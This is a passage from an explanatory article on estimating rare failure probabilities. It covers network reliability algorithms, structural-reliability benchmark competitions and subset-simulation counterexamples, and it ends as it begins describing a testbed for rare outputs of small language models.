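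The 2018 comparison covers a related problem in which links have random capacities and the network must carry a given flow. On a 6 × 6 grid with 60 links, a version of permutation Monte Carlo had the smallest relative error at every level of rarity tested, but splitting was better after adjustment for computing time.

Approximate zero-variance sampling, which L'Ecuyer and colleagues published in 2011, decides the state of one link at a time. The ideal probability of failing the next link is

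q·u₀ / (q·u₀ + (1 − q)·u₁)

where u₀ is the network's unreliability if that link fails and u₁ its unreliability if the link works, given the links already decided. These values are unknown, so the method replaces each with the probability of the most likely cut, which is the smallest set of undecided links whose failure would separate the nodes.

On the dodecahedron, suppose the method starts with a link at the first of the two nodes. If this link fails, two more failures isolate the node, so u₀ is about q². If it works, the most likely cut is the three links at the other node, so u₁ is about q³. The formula then sets the link's failure probability for sampling to about one half. If the link fails, the method almost always fails the node's other two links, and the draw has a weight of about q³ divided by one half, or 2q³. If the link works, the method almost always isolates the other node,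 and the weight is again about 2q³. Almost every draw therefore gives nearly the right answer, and the relative error goes to zero with q. The method needs up to two minimum-cut calculations for each link.

Networks whose nodes can fail may require new methods. *Approximate Zero-Variance Importance Sampling for Static Network Reliability Estimation with Node Failures* (Rai, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2016) extends the zero-variance method to failing nodes and applies it to rail systems. *Estimating Residual Connectivity for Random Graphs* (2015) considers whether the surviving nodes still form a connected graph, and notes that most established methods can't easily be adapted to this problem. One difficulty is that an additional failure can make the surviving graph connected, by removing a node that was isolated from the rest.

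Assuming that links fail independently can also leave out most of the risk. If a single shock with a probability of one in a million disables all three links at one of the two nodes, the dodecahedron's unreliability rises from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. *Static network reliability estimation under the Marshall-Olkin copula* (Botev, L'Ecuyer and colleagues, 2015) adapts permutation Monte Carlo, the turnip and splitting to failures caused by such shocks.

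### Algorithms with a guaranteed error

All of these samplers estimate their own errors from the draws, and these estimates can be wrong when the draws miss something important. David Karger found the first algorithm for network unreliability that guarantees its accuracy in advance. With high probability, it achieves any relative error the user chooses, in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the graph and the required accuracy. It estimates the probability that any part of the network is cut off, rather than the probability that two particular nodes are disconnected. On the dodecahedron, losing any part is about ten times as likely, at 20q³, because any of the 20 nodes can be isolated.

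If the unreliability is large enough, the algorithm uses crude Monte Carlo. Otherwise, nearly all of the failure probability comes from a manageable number of small cuts. The algorithm lists these and estimates the probability that all the links in at least one of them fail. The sampler used for the oscillator's overlapping half-spaces can also solve this problem, with cuts in place of half-spaces.

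The guarantee depends on the graph having few small cuts. A connected graph with n nodes has at most n(n − 1)/2 minimum cuts of the whole network, but it can have far more between two particular nodes. If ten separate two-link paths join those nodes, a minimum cut breaks one link on each path, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cuts in a graph of 12 nodes, compared with a limit of 66 for the whole network.

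The 2023 paper brought the algorithm's running time below the square of the number of nodes for the first time. One of its steps shrinks the graph by making randomly chosen links permanently reliable, and raises the failure probability of the rest to compensate. For example, if each link has a 10% chance of remaining at risk and then fails with probability 0.01, its overall failure probability is still 10⁻³. The smaller graph's unreliability is therefore an unbiased estimate of the original graph's, and failure is less rare in the smaller graph. *Network Unreliability in Almost-Linear Time* (2025) reduces the running time to almost linear in the size of the graph. For a 30-link benchmark, full enumeration is still better because it is exact. On larger graphs, such an algorithm could provide a reference probability whose error bound doesn't depend on the sample variance.

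## What did the benchmark competitions show?

A paper that introduces a simulation method usually compares it with one or two others on two or three problems, all chosen by its authors. Organised comparisons give several methods or teams the same problems, and structural engineers have held them since the early 1980s. These comparisons provide good evidence that some methods can handle very many inputs. They have done less to show which method is best, partly because teams mostly tested their own methods on functions they could see. The Black-box Reliability Challenge of 2019 hid its functions, but it also anonymised its participants. (The worked figures in this section are the author's own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

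### Two early studies

*Benchmark study on methods to determine collapse failure probabilities of redundant structures* (Grimmelt and Schuëller, 1982) dealt with structures that can lose a member without collapsing. The other members take over its load, so a collapse requires several members to fail in sequence, and a large frame has many possible sequences. One difficulty is combining the probabilities of these sequences. If ten sequences each have a probability of 10⁻⁴, the probability of collapse is 10⁻⁴ if they always occur together, but 10⁻³ if no two ever do. Two methods can therefore give the same probability for every sequence but collapse probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

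In 1993, Engelund and Rackwitz compared importance sampling methods. Two problems that rprepo credits to them, the plane RP107 and the sum of exponentials RP54, are still in use. The design point is easy to find in both, so differences between importance samplers come mainly from the sampling rather than the search for that point.

### The high-dimensional study of 2007

Schuëller's group at the University of Innsbruck proposed a larger study in 2004. In *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004), Schuëller and two colleagues showed that methods which work well with few inputs may become impractical with many, while some kinds of Monte Carlo simulation still work. The larger study, *Benchmark Study on Reliability Estimation in Higher Dimensions of Structural Systems*, compared the accuracy and computational efficiency of recent methods on three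 problems with many inputs. These covered linear and nonlinear systems with uncertain materials, uncertain loads or both. One was an embankment dam, and the study also included first-passage failure of vibrating structures.

This study tested the effect of dimension more than the effect of extreme rarity, because its failure probabilities were not extremely small. A set of test problems hosted by CNRS, the French national research centre, gives a reference value of 2.41 × 10⁻⁴ for one case of the third problem. rprepo lists 6.03 × 10⁻⁵ for RP202, which is also from this study. For a 10% error, crude Monte Carlo would need about 415,000 draws in the first case and 1.7 million in the second.

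The organisers entered a method of their own. FWF, the Austrian Science Fund, describes the benchmark as the culmination of a project that had introduced line sampling, and Pradlwarter, Schuëller and colleagues (2007), in *Application of line sampling simulation method to reliability benchmark problems*, applied it to the shared problems. Line sampling works in the space of standard normal inputs:

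1. Choose a direction that leads towards failure, such as the direction of the design point.
2. Draw a random vector and remove its component along that direction.
3. From there, search along the direction for the distance c at which g reaches zero. The probability of failure on this line is Φ(−c), provided that everything beyond c fails.

The estimate is the average of Φ(−c) over many lines. If the boundary is a plane perpendicular to the chosen direction, c is the same on every line, so one line gives the exact answer in any number of dimensions. On the slightly curved boundary of RP22, about 20 lines give a 10% error, while crude Monte Carlo needs 24,000 draws for the same accuracy. However, each line takes several evaluations of g. Because the method relies on one direction, a search towards the mechanical fuse's known failure region would never find the region on the other side.

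*Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems* (Au, Ching and Beck, 2006) tested three versions of subset simulation. The original uses Markov chains and applies to all three benchmark problems. The second is for first-passage problems in which only the load is random. It copies a motion that has reached an intermediate level, keeps the load up to that moment, and draws a new load for the remaining time. This gives valid conditional samples without a Markov chain, but it can't vary a property such as stiffness, which is fixed from the start. The third version combines the first two to handle uncertain structures as well.

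Katafygiotis and Cheung (2007) contributed two more methods in *Application of spherical subset simulation method and auxiliary domain method*. Spherical subset simulation divides the failure region into parts, estimates the probability of each part as a product of larger probabilities, and adds up the results. The auxiliary domain method first explores the failure region with a Markov chain, then approximates it by a union of half-spaces. It samples this union directly, as Au and Beck did for the linear oscillator, and uses it as the starting level for a modified subset simulation. If the approximation is good, the method can need fewer levels than ordinary subset simulation.

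The *Benchmark Study* cites two other papers from the same journal issue. Jensen's is about approximating the limit-state function for linear dynamic systems, and Ghanem's is about the dam.

Au and colleagues concluded that all three versions of subset simulation were effective in high dimensions, and that using knowledge of the system made them somewhat more efficient. Katafygiotis and Cheung found both of their methods efficient. These results are good evidence that high dimension alone doesn't make simulation fail, but weaker evidence for ranking the methods, because each team ran methods it had developed on problems it could study in advance.

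### The rules of the 2019 challenge

TNO's Department of Structural Reliability wanted a more impartial test. In the *Introduction* to Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019, the organisers object that earlier comparisons were limited in scope, disclosed only final results, and let analysts explore the problems in unrealistic ways. The idea for the challenge came from a workshop in Delft in January 2018. TNO announced it in December 2018 and ran it from 28 March to 4 December 2019.

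TNO hosted the limit-state functions on its server. Participants ran their methods on their own computers, sent input values over the internet, and received values of g. They knew the input distributions, but only the TNO team knew the functions. The organisers describe this as the first challenge in structural reliability with true black boxes.

The challenge's *Challenge problems* page lists 16 problems with a single limit-state function and 11 whose systems may have several components. Participants could make at most 10,000 evaluations per problem. For the second group, the server returned a value for each component and one for the whole system, but the organisers did not say how the system value depended on the components.

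Some functions used iterative calculations that could fail to converge, as a finite-element analysis can, and the server then returned no number. For the first group, the organisers promised that this would not happen at reasonable inputs where the system survives, so a participant could count a missing value at a reasonable input as a failure. Crude Monte Carlo only needs to know whether the system fails at each input, but a method that follows the slope of g or fits a surface to it would have no value to use at that point. The organisers made no such promise for the second group, so a missing value there could mean either survival or failure.

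Participants could evaluate the three tutorial problems as many times as they liked. The organisers disclosed everything about RP8 and RP22, and presented RP33 in the same form as the challenge problems. RP33 was also one of the 11 problems in the second group. A participant who noticed this could have estimated its failure probability to within 10% from about 39,000 crude Monte Carlo draws on the tutorial version, without using any of the official budget.

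### How far 10,000 evaluations go

The budget determines which problems crude Monte Carlo can solve. The table uses the failure probabilities that rprepo lists for the 27 problems:

| Expected failures in 10,000 draws | Number of problems | Relative error of crude Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 5 | Under 10% |
| 10 to 100 | 6 | 11–20% |
| 1 to 10 | 6 | 32–98% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 4 | 120–177% |
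| Less than 0.1 | 6 | Over 400% |

Ten of the listed probabilities are below 10⁻⁴. On these problems, at least half of crude Monte Carlo runs would contain no failures, and the method does worse than always estimating zero. On the other 17, a run would contain at least one failure on average. If RP202's listed reliability index is right and its listed probability is wrong, the counts become nine and 18. Correcting the reference values for RP14, RP25 and RP31 moves each to a different row but doesn't change the counts.

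Crude Monte Carlo could therefore give a usable answer on 11 problems, with an error of 20% or less. These problems can still expose a bad method, as RP89 does with FORM, but a more sophisticated method has to beat crude Monte Carlo on them to justify its complexity.

For the rarest problems, a limit of 10,000 evaluations is enough for a rough estimate. By Beck and Zuev's error formula, subset simulation with that many evaluations would have a relative error of about 40% on RP28, which has the lowest listed probability, 1.46 × 10⁻⁷. A method suited to the problem needs far fewer evaluations, as importance sampling does on RP107. Ten thousand evaluations would still be a lot for a real structure, because at one minute each they would take about a week on one processor.

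One submission per problem is also too few to separate skill from luck. RP201, the five-storey frame, has a listed failure probability of 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, so a crude Monte Carlo run of 10,000 samples produces 1.05 failures on average. In 37% of runs there is exactly one failure, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴, within 5% of the reference. Another 35% of runs produce no failures. A participant whose run had one failure would appear to have solved the problem almost perfectly, even though the method's relative error is nearly 100%. Repeated runs would reveal this, but each would need its own budget.

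### What hiding the functions prevents

TNO's participants could see neither the functions nor the reference failure probabilities. An analyst who can see a function can choose a method that suits it or start a search next to each failure region, and one who also knows the reference probability can adjust the settings until the estimate agrees with it and report only the last run. Any trial runs the participants made on the official problems counted toward the same limit of 10,000 evaluations.

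However, most of the functions had already been published. For 22 of the 27, rprepo lists sources from 2018 or earlier. Some were recognisable from their inputs alone. RP28, for example, has two normal inputs with means of 78,064 and 0.0104, which are unlikely to occur together by chance. RP107's ten standard normal inputs are less distinctive, but evaluating the function once at the origin gives 15.81, or 5√10. A participant who knew the literature could then look up the formula and calculate the failure probability exactly.

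TNO's versions of some finite-element problems were harder to recognise. CNRS gives realistic input data for the frame in RP201, but participants saw only 21 standard normal variables. The organisers could also have rotated the standard normal variables at random and multiplied g by a positive constant. Neither step changes the failure probability, and together they would have disguised the value of g at the origin and the equal slopes in RP107.

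New functions are even safer. RP203, a geotechnical problem, came from a paper that van den Eijnden and colleagues had submitted but not yet published, according to the challenge's *References*.

The hidden rule for combining components was also easy to discover. The system value always equals the smaller component value in RP33 and the larger in RP25. A few evaluations would distinguish these two rules, although more complicated combinations such as RP60's would take longer.

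Even with perfectly hidden functions, the challenge would have tested teams as well as methods. An experienced analyst may notice a suspicious result and switch methods halfway through, and readers couldn't tell from the final estimate how much of its accuracy came from the methods and how much from the analyst's judgment.

### What TNO published

TNO announced the results on 20 December 2019. The challenge's *Results* page summarises them in three plots. One compares the submitted reliability indices with the reference values, and the other two also show how many evaluations each submission used. The participants are anonymised, so readers can't tell whose method produced which result. TNO also released the functions, the reference solutions and the server code, but there is no scored ranking.

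Plotting reliability indices also makes errors in the failure probability look small. On RP107, an estimate that is twice the true probability lowers the index only from 5.00 to 4.86.

The reference lines may also be misleading in a few places. For RP31, the listed index is 3.58, but the printed formula gives 2.72. If the server used that formula, an exact answer would appear far below the line.

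Participants shared the details of their algorithms at a workshop in Delft on 24 and 25 February 2020. The organisers planned a brief report and at least one journal paper, but neither seems to have appeared. They also intended the challenge to be the first of a series, and their site still has a call for volunteers to organise the next one.

BBComp, the competition that inspired TNO, published much more. It tests methods for finding the minimum of a hidden function. Its 2019 single-objective track at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation, had ten participants and 1,000 problems. The organisers released every participant's best value on every problem and a ranking with the methods' names. Optimisation is easier to score because a participant can prove a lower value by giving the point where it occurs. A lower estimate of a failure probability is not better in itself, and no single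 evaluation can confirm it, so its score depends on the reference value.

The most useful result of the 2019 challenge may be its problems, which OTBenchmark and others now use. Later comparisons, such as *Active learning for structural reliability*, which compares 39 strategies, do name the methods they test.

### Other competitions

In *Probability Box Propagation* (2018), Sadeghi, De Angelis and colleagues proposed a challenge in which the input distributions are uncertain. For example, the mean of each input might lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and its standard deviation between 1.5 and 2. The task is to find the highest and lowest failure probabilities that these ranges allow. A method therefore has to search over distributions as well as estimate probabilities, and an error in either can make the resulting range wrong. In the simplest problem, which has two inputs and a boundary made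 of straight lines, the highest probability is 0.439 and the lowest is 0.026.

The challenge has three main functions, each with a two-input and a ten-input version, and an oscillator problem with six inputs. Sadeghi and colleagues published the formulas and asked participants to treat them as black boxes and count their own evaluations. This is much easier to organise than running a server, but it relies on participants to follow the rules. The organisers gave reference values only for the two-input versions of the three main functions. Teams from Zurich, Liverpool and Innsbruck had agreed to take part, and the organisers promised to publish the results in a journal paper.

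In 2022, the Stochastics Working Group of NAFEMS, an engineering simulation association, set a smaller problem. It was a version of the strength-and-load problem in which the engineer must estimate the strength distribution from limited data. Even a perfect simulation method could give the wrong failure probability, because the estimated distribution may be wrong.

In computer science, QComp compares software tools rather than teams of analysts. *The 2019 comparison of tools for the analysis of quantitative formal models* reports QComp's first round, which covered Markov chains and related models. One standard task is to find the probability of reaching a given state, as in the overflow problem for two queues. The entrants included tools that solve the equations numerically and tools that simulate. A tool must read the whole model to analyse it, so the organisers can't hide the function as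 TNO did.

QComp judged the tools on versatility and usability as well as performance. Versatility matters in reliability too, because a method that is very fast on one class of problem may not apply to another. *Benchmark of Emerging Structural Reliability Methods* (2019), by Sepúlveda and Faber, therefore determines which methods apply to each class, such as static or dynamic problems, before comparing their efficiency.

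## Do good results on a standard test suite carry over to new problems?

Good results carry over to problems that are hard for the same reasons, but an engineer with a new structure rarely knows in advance what makes it hard. Subset simulation did well in the 2007 study and on several functions in OpenTURNS's run. On RP110, which has only two inputs, a run of ordinary size often gives an answer a hundred times too low. (The worked figures in this section are the author's own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

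### Where subset simulation fails

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, presented several functions that cause trouble for subset simulation. rprepo took RP110 and RP111 from the journal version, Breitung (2019). In RP110 both inputs are standard normal, and g is the smaller of two components:

- g₁ is 0.85 − 0.1X₁ up to X₁ = 3.5, and 4 − X₁ beyond that
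- g₂ is 2.3 − X₂ up to X₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1X₂ beyond that

The system fails if X₁ reaches 4 or X₂ reaches 5. The failure probability is therefore Φ(−4) + Φ(−5), or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from X₁.

The difficulty is that g₂ falls steeply at first and then slowly, while g₁ does the opposite. The table shows which samples subset simulation keeps on average, with 1,000 samples per level and levels of one tenth:

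| Level | Keeps X₁ above | or X₂ above | Samples past the X₁ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.61 | 49 |
| 2 | 3.73 | 2.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.81 | 3.11 | 7 |
| 4 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 50 |

At the second level, about a hundred samples continue, and on average only one of them is near the main failure region. If none is, the later samples all move towards X₂ = 5, and the run returns about Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is too low by a factor of 111. If three are, the estimate is roughly three times too high. If the samples were independent, 39% of runs would miss the region. The actual share is higher because samples from the same Markov chain tend to fall close together.

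In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) measured how often this matters by running subset simulation 10,000 times on RP110 at each of four sample sizes. They used a conditional probability of one fifth for each level instead of one tenth. The last column below gives the relative error of crude Monte Carlo with the same number of evaluations.

| Samples per level | Average evaluations | Mean estimate | Relative error | Crude Monte Carlo |
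|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,386 | 3.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 407% | 362% |
| 500 | 4,527 | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 290% | 263% |
| 1,000 | 8,428 | 3.21 × 10⁻⁵ | 192% | 193% |
| 4,000 | 29,347 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 92% | 103% |

Subset simulation has practically no advantage over crude Monte Carlo on this function. Its mean estimate is still within about 2% of the true value for the three larger sample sizes, because a few estimates that are much too high offset the many that are much too low. Kanjilal and Bect also give the root-mean-square error of the estimate's base-10 logarithm, which is 1.56 for 1,000 samples per level. If runs that lost the main region gave estimates about a hundred times too low, this error implies that slightly more than half of the runs lost it. At 4,000 samples per level, roughly one run in ten did.

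### Four equal regions

RP111, with g = 12.5 − |X₁X₂|, has four failure regions of equal probability, one in each quarter of the plane. Breitung ran subset simulation 50 times on a version with 15 in place of 12.5. One run found a single region, 11 found two, 29 found three and nine found all four. He warned that missing regions could lead to systematic underestimates of the failure probability, even after averaging several runs.

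Kanjilal and Bect tested a version with 12 in place of 12.5 and found no such underestimation. By symmetry, each level's conditional probability is the same in every region, so a run that has lost two regions after the first level still multiplies the correct conditional probabilities. On RP110 the two regions have different conditional probabilities, so losing one changes the estimate.

On their version of RP111, crude Monte Carlo would need about 80 times as many evaluations as subset simulation with 1,000 samples per level. With the same settings, subset simulation gives no such reduction on RP110, although both functions have two standard normal inputs and more than one failure region. An engineer who knew only these shared features could not tell which result to expect. Losing failure regions can also matter when the total probability is right, for example if the engineer wants to know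 every way a structure can fail.

### Replies to the counterexamples

One remedy is to take more samples. With 10,000 samples per level and a level probability of one tenth, about ten samples should be near RP110's main region at the second level, so a run would seldom lose it. Such a run takes about 46,000 evaluations. Breitung accepts that more samples can solve any of his examples, but objects that someone can always construct a harder one, up to the point where the method needs as many samples as crude Monte Carlo. More practically, he objects that a failed run looks like a successful one, so the user doesn't know when more samples are necessary.

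Repeated runs help with this. If each run has a 55% chance of losing the main region, the chance that ten runs all lose it is only 0.25%. Runs that keep the region would give estimates about a hundred times higher, which any analyst would notice. But if each run has a 99% chance of losing the region, all ten will lose it about 90% of the time, and their estimates will be consistent but wrong.

Choosing a better limit-state function can also help, since many functions describe the same failure event. For example, min(4 − X₁, 5 − X₂) has the same failure region as RP110, and subset simulation works well on it because both components fall at the same rate. Dividing the second component by 10 doesn't change when the system fails, but on average only about 0.14 of the first 1,000 samples then pass the first level near X₁ = 4, so most runs will miss the main part of the failure region.

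Changing a component's units could divide its value by 10. The problem in RP110 can therefore also occur in a structure that fails by either excessive stress or excessive displacement, if the engineer combines the two margins without putting them on a common scale. In *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, Yang, Cao and colleagues study how linear, exponential and scaled forms of the components affect subset simulation, and propose an improvement.

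Breitung makes a similar point by replacing one linear component with an S-shaped one. He reports that the estimate changed from about Φ(−4) to about Φ(−5), although the failure region stayed the same. But the S-shaped component as printed never exceeds 0.5, so it would determine g almost everywhere and lead the samples to the correct region. Multiplying it by 20 would produce the failure he describes, so the printed formula may lack a scale factor.

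Kanjilal and Bect's directional subset simulation divides the input space into sectors that meet at the origin and gives each sector its own sequence of levels. Fast progress in one sector then can't remove the samples from another. With a sector boundary between RP110's two failure regions and 1,000 samples per level, the root-mean-square error in the base-10 logarithm of the estimated failure probability fell from 1.56 to 0.33, which reduced the typical error from a factor of 36 to a factor of about 2.

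The result depends on where the dividing line goes. Dividing the plane along the X₂ axis put the main region in the same sector as half of the other one, and the error was 1.58, no better than before. A line at a random angle would leave both regions mostly in the same sector about half the time. Choosing a division is even harder with many inputs, because splitting every axis at zero gives four sectors for two inputs but more than a million for 20. On the version of RP111 tested, the new method found all the regions but estimated the total probability slightly less accurately, because it had to divide its samples among more sectors.

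Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, propose another variant to address the same weakness, for problems in which the chains fail to explore the whole input space. Blandfort suggests in a dissertation that deliberately changing the geometry of the failure boundary can help verify a result. The OpenTURNS documentation page *Subset sampling method* also warns users that counterexamples exist.

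Breitung prefers to look for design points first, as FORM does. This works on RP110, where a standard FORM search from the origin reaches X₁ = 4 in two steps and gives Φ(−4), less than 1% below the true probability. But on RP89, FORM fails badly, while subset simulation comes close to the true probability. A suite with only one of these problems would therefore favor FORM if it had RP110 and subset simulation if it had RP89. Starting the FORM search from several points makes it more reliable, but nobody knows how many points are enough for a function with 100 inputs.

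### The 39-strategy benchmark

Results from a larger suite should depend less on any one problem. *Active learning for structural reliability* compares methods that use a surrogate, an approximation of g that is faster to compute. These methods fit the surrogate to a small number of evaluations of g, use it to estimate the failure probability, and then evaluate g at the points that should improve the estimate most. They repeat these steps until they meet a stopping rule.

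The benchmark built its 39 strategies from four components:

- The surrogate is Kriging, which interpolates between evaluated points and estimates its own error elsewhere; a polynomial chaos expansion, which is a sum of polynomials; or PC-Kriging, which combines the two.
- The reliability method that runs on the surrogate is crude Monte Carlo, importance sampling or subset simulation.
- The learning function chooses the next point to evaluate. One option, U, picks the point where the surrogate is least sure of the sign of g. The others are the expected feasibility function (EFF) and the fraction of bootstrap replicates (FBR), which uses disagreement among surrogates fitted to resampled data.
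- The stopping rule ends the run when the bounds on the reliability index β are close together, when β stops changing, or when both conditions hold.

Eleven of the 20 problems came from TNO's repository. The problems had between two and 100 inputs, and failure probabilities from 3.1 × 10⁻² down to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Each strategy ran 15 times on nearly every problem. Including two baseline methods that used no surrogate, there were about 12,300 runs. The evaluation budget was small, at most 130 evaluations for problems with two inputs and 1,300 for those with 100 inputs.

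The benchmark used three measures. The first was the relative error in β. The second was the number of evaluations, but runs with an error in β above 5% were ranked last. The third was the error multiplied by the number of evaluations and divided by the median number of evaluations for that problem.

No strategy was best on every problem or by every measure. The strategy that combined PC-Kriging with subset simulation, EFF and the stability rule ranked first for the number of evaluations. It needed at most twice the smallest successful number in 69% of runs, and at most five times that number in 88%. PC-Kriging with subset simulation, U and the combined stopping rule ranked first for accuracy.

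The choice of surrogate strongly affected the rankings, and PC-Kriging took about half of the first places. The three reliability methods performed more similarly, with subset simulation slightly ahead. On the hardest problems, however, the reliability method was the main cause of failure. When the three methods were run directly on the real functions with very large samples, crude Monte Carlo failed on three problems and importance sampling on four, so a perfect surrogate would not have helped in those cases.

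The recommendations depend on the number of inputs and the failure probability. A β of 3.5 corresponds to a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

| Component | Under 20 inputs | 20 to 100 inputs | β up to 3.5 | β of 3.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | PC-Kriging | Polynomial chaos | Either | PC-Kriging |
| Reliability method | Subset simulation | Subset simulation | Subset simulation | Subset simulation |
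| Learning function | U | FBR | FBR or U | U |
| Stopping rule | Bounds or combined | Bounds or combined for accuracy, stability for efficiency | Bounds or combined | Bounds |

Kriging, the most common surrogate in the literature, did poorly on problems with many inputs. EFF also became considerably worse as the number of inputs rose, and almost every option did worse when failures were rarer.

Subset simulation appears in every column, but this is little evidence of how it performs on functions like RP110. The benchmark covered only problems with a single limit-state function, and rprepo lists RP110 with two, so the suite probably did not include it. The reference values for the four rarest problems also came from subset simulation, with very large samples. If those runs had missed a failure region, a strategy that missed the same region would have appeared correct.

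One of the hardest problems had four failure regions and a reference probability of 7.83 × 10⁻⁷, so it was almost certainly RP111. The reference was about 3% below the exact value of 8.04 × 10⁻⁷, a small error for this benchmark.

The benchmark also offers some evidence that good results carry over. Its recommended approach was entered in TNO's 2019 challenge without access to the formulas, so it couldn't be tuned to them. *Active learning for structural reliability* reports that it was the most efficient entry on 24 of the 27 problems. But at least nine of the benchmark's 20 problems were also in the challenge, so the two sets of results are not independent. The challenge shows that the approach works without access to the formulas, but it is weaker evidence that the approach works on new kinds of problem.

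### How a suite can mislead

Researchers have used some of these functions for decades, and new papers still rely on small examples. Kanjilal and Bect test their method on two functions of two inputs, both based on Breitung's counterexamples. In *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026) want to find designs with failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁸. They illustrate their method on the two-input Styblinski–Tang function, a standard test function in optimisation.

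Simple functions help explain a method because readers can see in a plot where the samples go. They are less useful as evidence of performance, since a researcher who knows where the failure regions are can choose settings that suit them. On a version of RP111, Kanjilal and Bect first used four sectors that matched the four failure regions exactly. They also reported results for eight sectors, which were worse, and for the badly placed line on RP110. Without these additional results, readers could not have known how much the method depends on such choices.

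Tuning can also make a noisy method look accurate when the researcher knows the reference probability. Suppose a method is unbiased with a 30% relative error, and the researcher tries 20 settings that make no real difference. The estimate closest to the reference will typically be within about 1.3% of it. Reporting only that estimate would make the method seem more than 20 times as accurate as it is.

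Selecting problems has a similar effect. Suppose two methods are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning on any problem. Over 20 independent problems, the first method has a 99.9% chance of winning at least four. A paper that reported only four of those wins could make the first method look clearly better.

Researchers can also choose which performance measure to report. In the 39-strategy benchmark, polynomial chaos expansions were among the ten best strategies by number of evaluations but ranked lower by accuracy. A researcher who favored them could report only the first ranking.

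Even an accurate summary can hide failures. The mean estimate on RP110 was almost exactly right even at sample sizes where most individual runs were badly wrong. An engineer usually makes only one run, and the mean of 10,000 runs doesn't show how accurate that run will be.

Measuring errors in β, as in TNO's plots, can also hide failures. On RP111, an estimate that counts only two of the four regions has an error of 2.9% in β, within the 5% limit for a successful run in the 39-strategy benchmark. On RP110, missing the main region changes β from 4 to 5, an error of 25%, which would exceed the limit.

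### Remedies

Hiding the test functions, as in the 2019 challenge, makes it harder to tune a method to them but doesn't add variety to the suite. If every hidden function has a single failure region, a method that can find only one region will still do well.

Randomly changing known functions is an easier way to make new test problems. In black-box optimisation, testers can shift and rotate a function at random because this moves its minimum without changing the minimum value. In reliability, rotating standard normal inputs leaves the failure probability unchanged, but shifting them changes it. Moving RP107's plane from 5 to 4.9 standard deviations from the origin raises the failure probability by 67%, so each shift requires a new reference value.

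A rotation would expose a method that works only when its sectors line up with the failure regions, but not the weakness of subset simulation on functions like RP110. That weakness depends on how quickly the components fall, so testers can look for it by multiplying each component by a random positive number, as with the change of units above. This leaves the failure region and the reference probability unchanged.

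Replacing g with its cube also preserves the failure region. Subset simulation would give exactly the same results, because it uses only how the samples rank by g, but a surrogate would have to fit a very different function. A good set of random changes includes several kinds, since each affects different methods.

Held-out problems test whether a method's settings work on functions that weren't used to choose them. A researcher could pick the best of the 39 strategies on 19 problems and test it on the twentieth, but the test would be too easy if the 19 included a problem very similar to the twentieth. For example, RP28, RP75 and RP111 all depend on the product of two normal inputs, and RP22's boundary is one of the four-branch function's curved boundaries, moved from distance 3 to distance 2.5. Holding out whole families would be better, such as every function based on a product or every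 system with several failure regions. For a language model, the equivalent would be to hold out whole input distributions.

A suite of 20 problems contains few distinct families, and some have only one member, so a method's average over three or four held-out families is a very rough guide to its performance on the next one. Adding more two-input functions from the same families would not make that average much more reliable.

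Problems built to break a particular method are more informative for their size than other test problems. RP110, whose failure probability is known exactly, revealed a weakness in subset simulation that more functions like RP33 would not have revealed. But a counterexample doesn't show how often real structures have the same feature. Once it is published, researchers also start designing methods to solve it, as Kanjilal and Bect did with RP110. Success on it shows that a new method fixes the known weakness, but finding that method's own weaknesses requires new counterexamples.

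Any of these tests is more useful when papers report the worst cases. For each problem, a paper could give the share of runs that were wrong by more than a factor of two and the share wrong by more than a factor of ten. These shares are easier to interpret than a mean, and they can include estimates of zero, whose logarithmic error is infinite. Many runs on RP110 were wrong by a factor of about a hundred, and these shares would make such large errors easy to see.

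Finding a method's rare failures takes many runs. If a method fails badly in 5% of runs, there is a 46% chance that 15 runs, the number used in the 39-strategy benchmark, will include no bad result. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 59 runs. RP110 takes so little computing to evaluate that running subset simulation on it 10,000 times is easy, but a surrogate-based method needs much more computing for each run.

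## How are rare-output estimators for language models tested now?

The closest equivalent of TNO's repository for language models comes from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their testbed has reference probabilities for almost 6,000 small problems, and other researchers have since used it to test a form of multilevel splitting. Tests on full generated text are newer, and most have weaker references. (The worked figures in this section, and the comparisons with engineering methods, are the author's own unless a source is named.)

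A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. Wu and Hilton always take the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness is in the input. If Mᵢ(x) is the logit of token i for input x, the limit-state function for a target token t is

g(x) = maxᵢ≠ₜ Mᵢ(x) − Mₜ(x)

Failure here means only that the target token comes out on top. Most target tokens are harmless.

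### Eight kinds of random text

The models are transformers, the usual design for language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Eight input distributions each produce inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. They include hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, a scream in capital letters, English words, Spanish words, and letters paired with words that start with them ("A for American R for Return"). Apart from a few fixed tokens, each token is drawn independently of the others, so the English inputs have realistic word frequencies but no grammar.

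For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token came first. One such run provides references for the whole vocabulary. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. (The hexadecimal distribution had only 159 such tokens on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model, so they used them all.)

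An estimator may make about 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls per target. With that budget, crude Monte Carlo would produce an average of 0.66 failures at the top of the probability range and 0.00007 at the bottom.

### Two samplers and two extrapolations

Wu and Hilton tested four estimators. Two use importance sampling over inputs:

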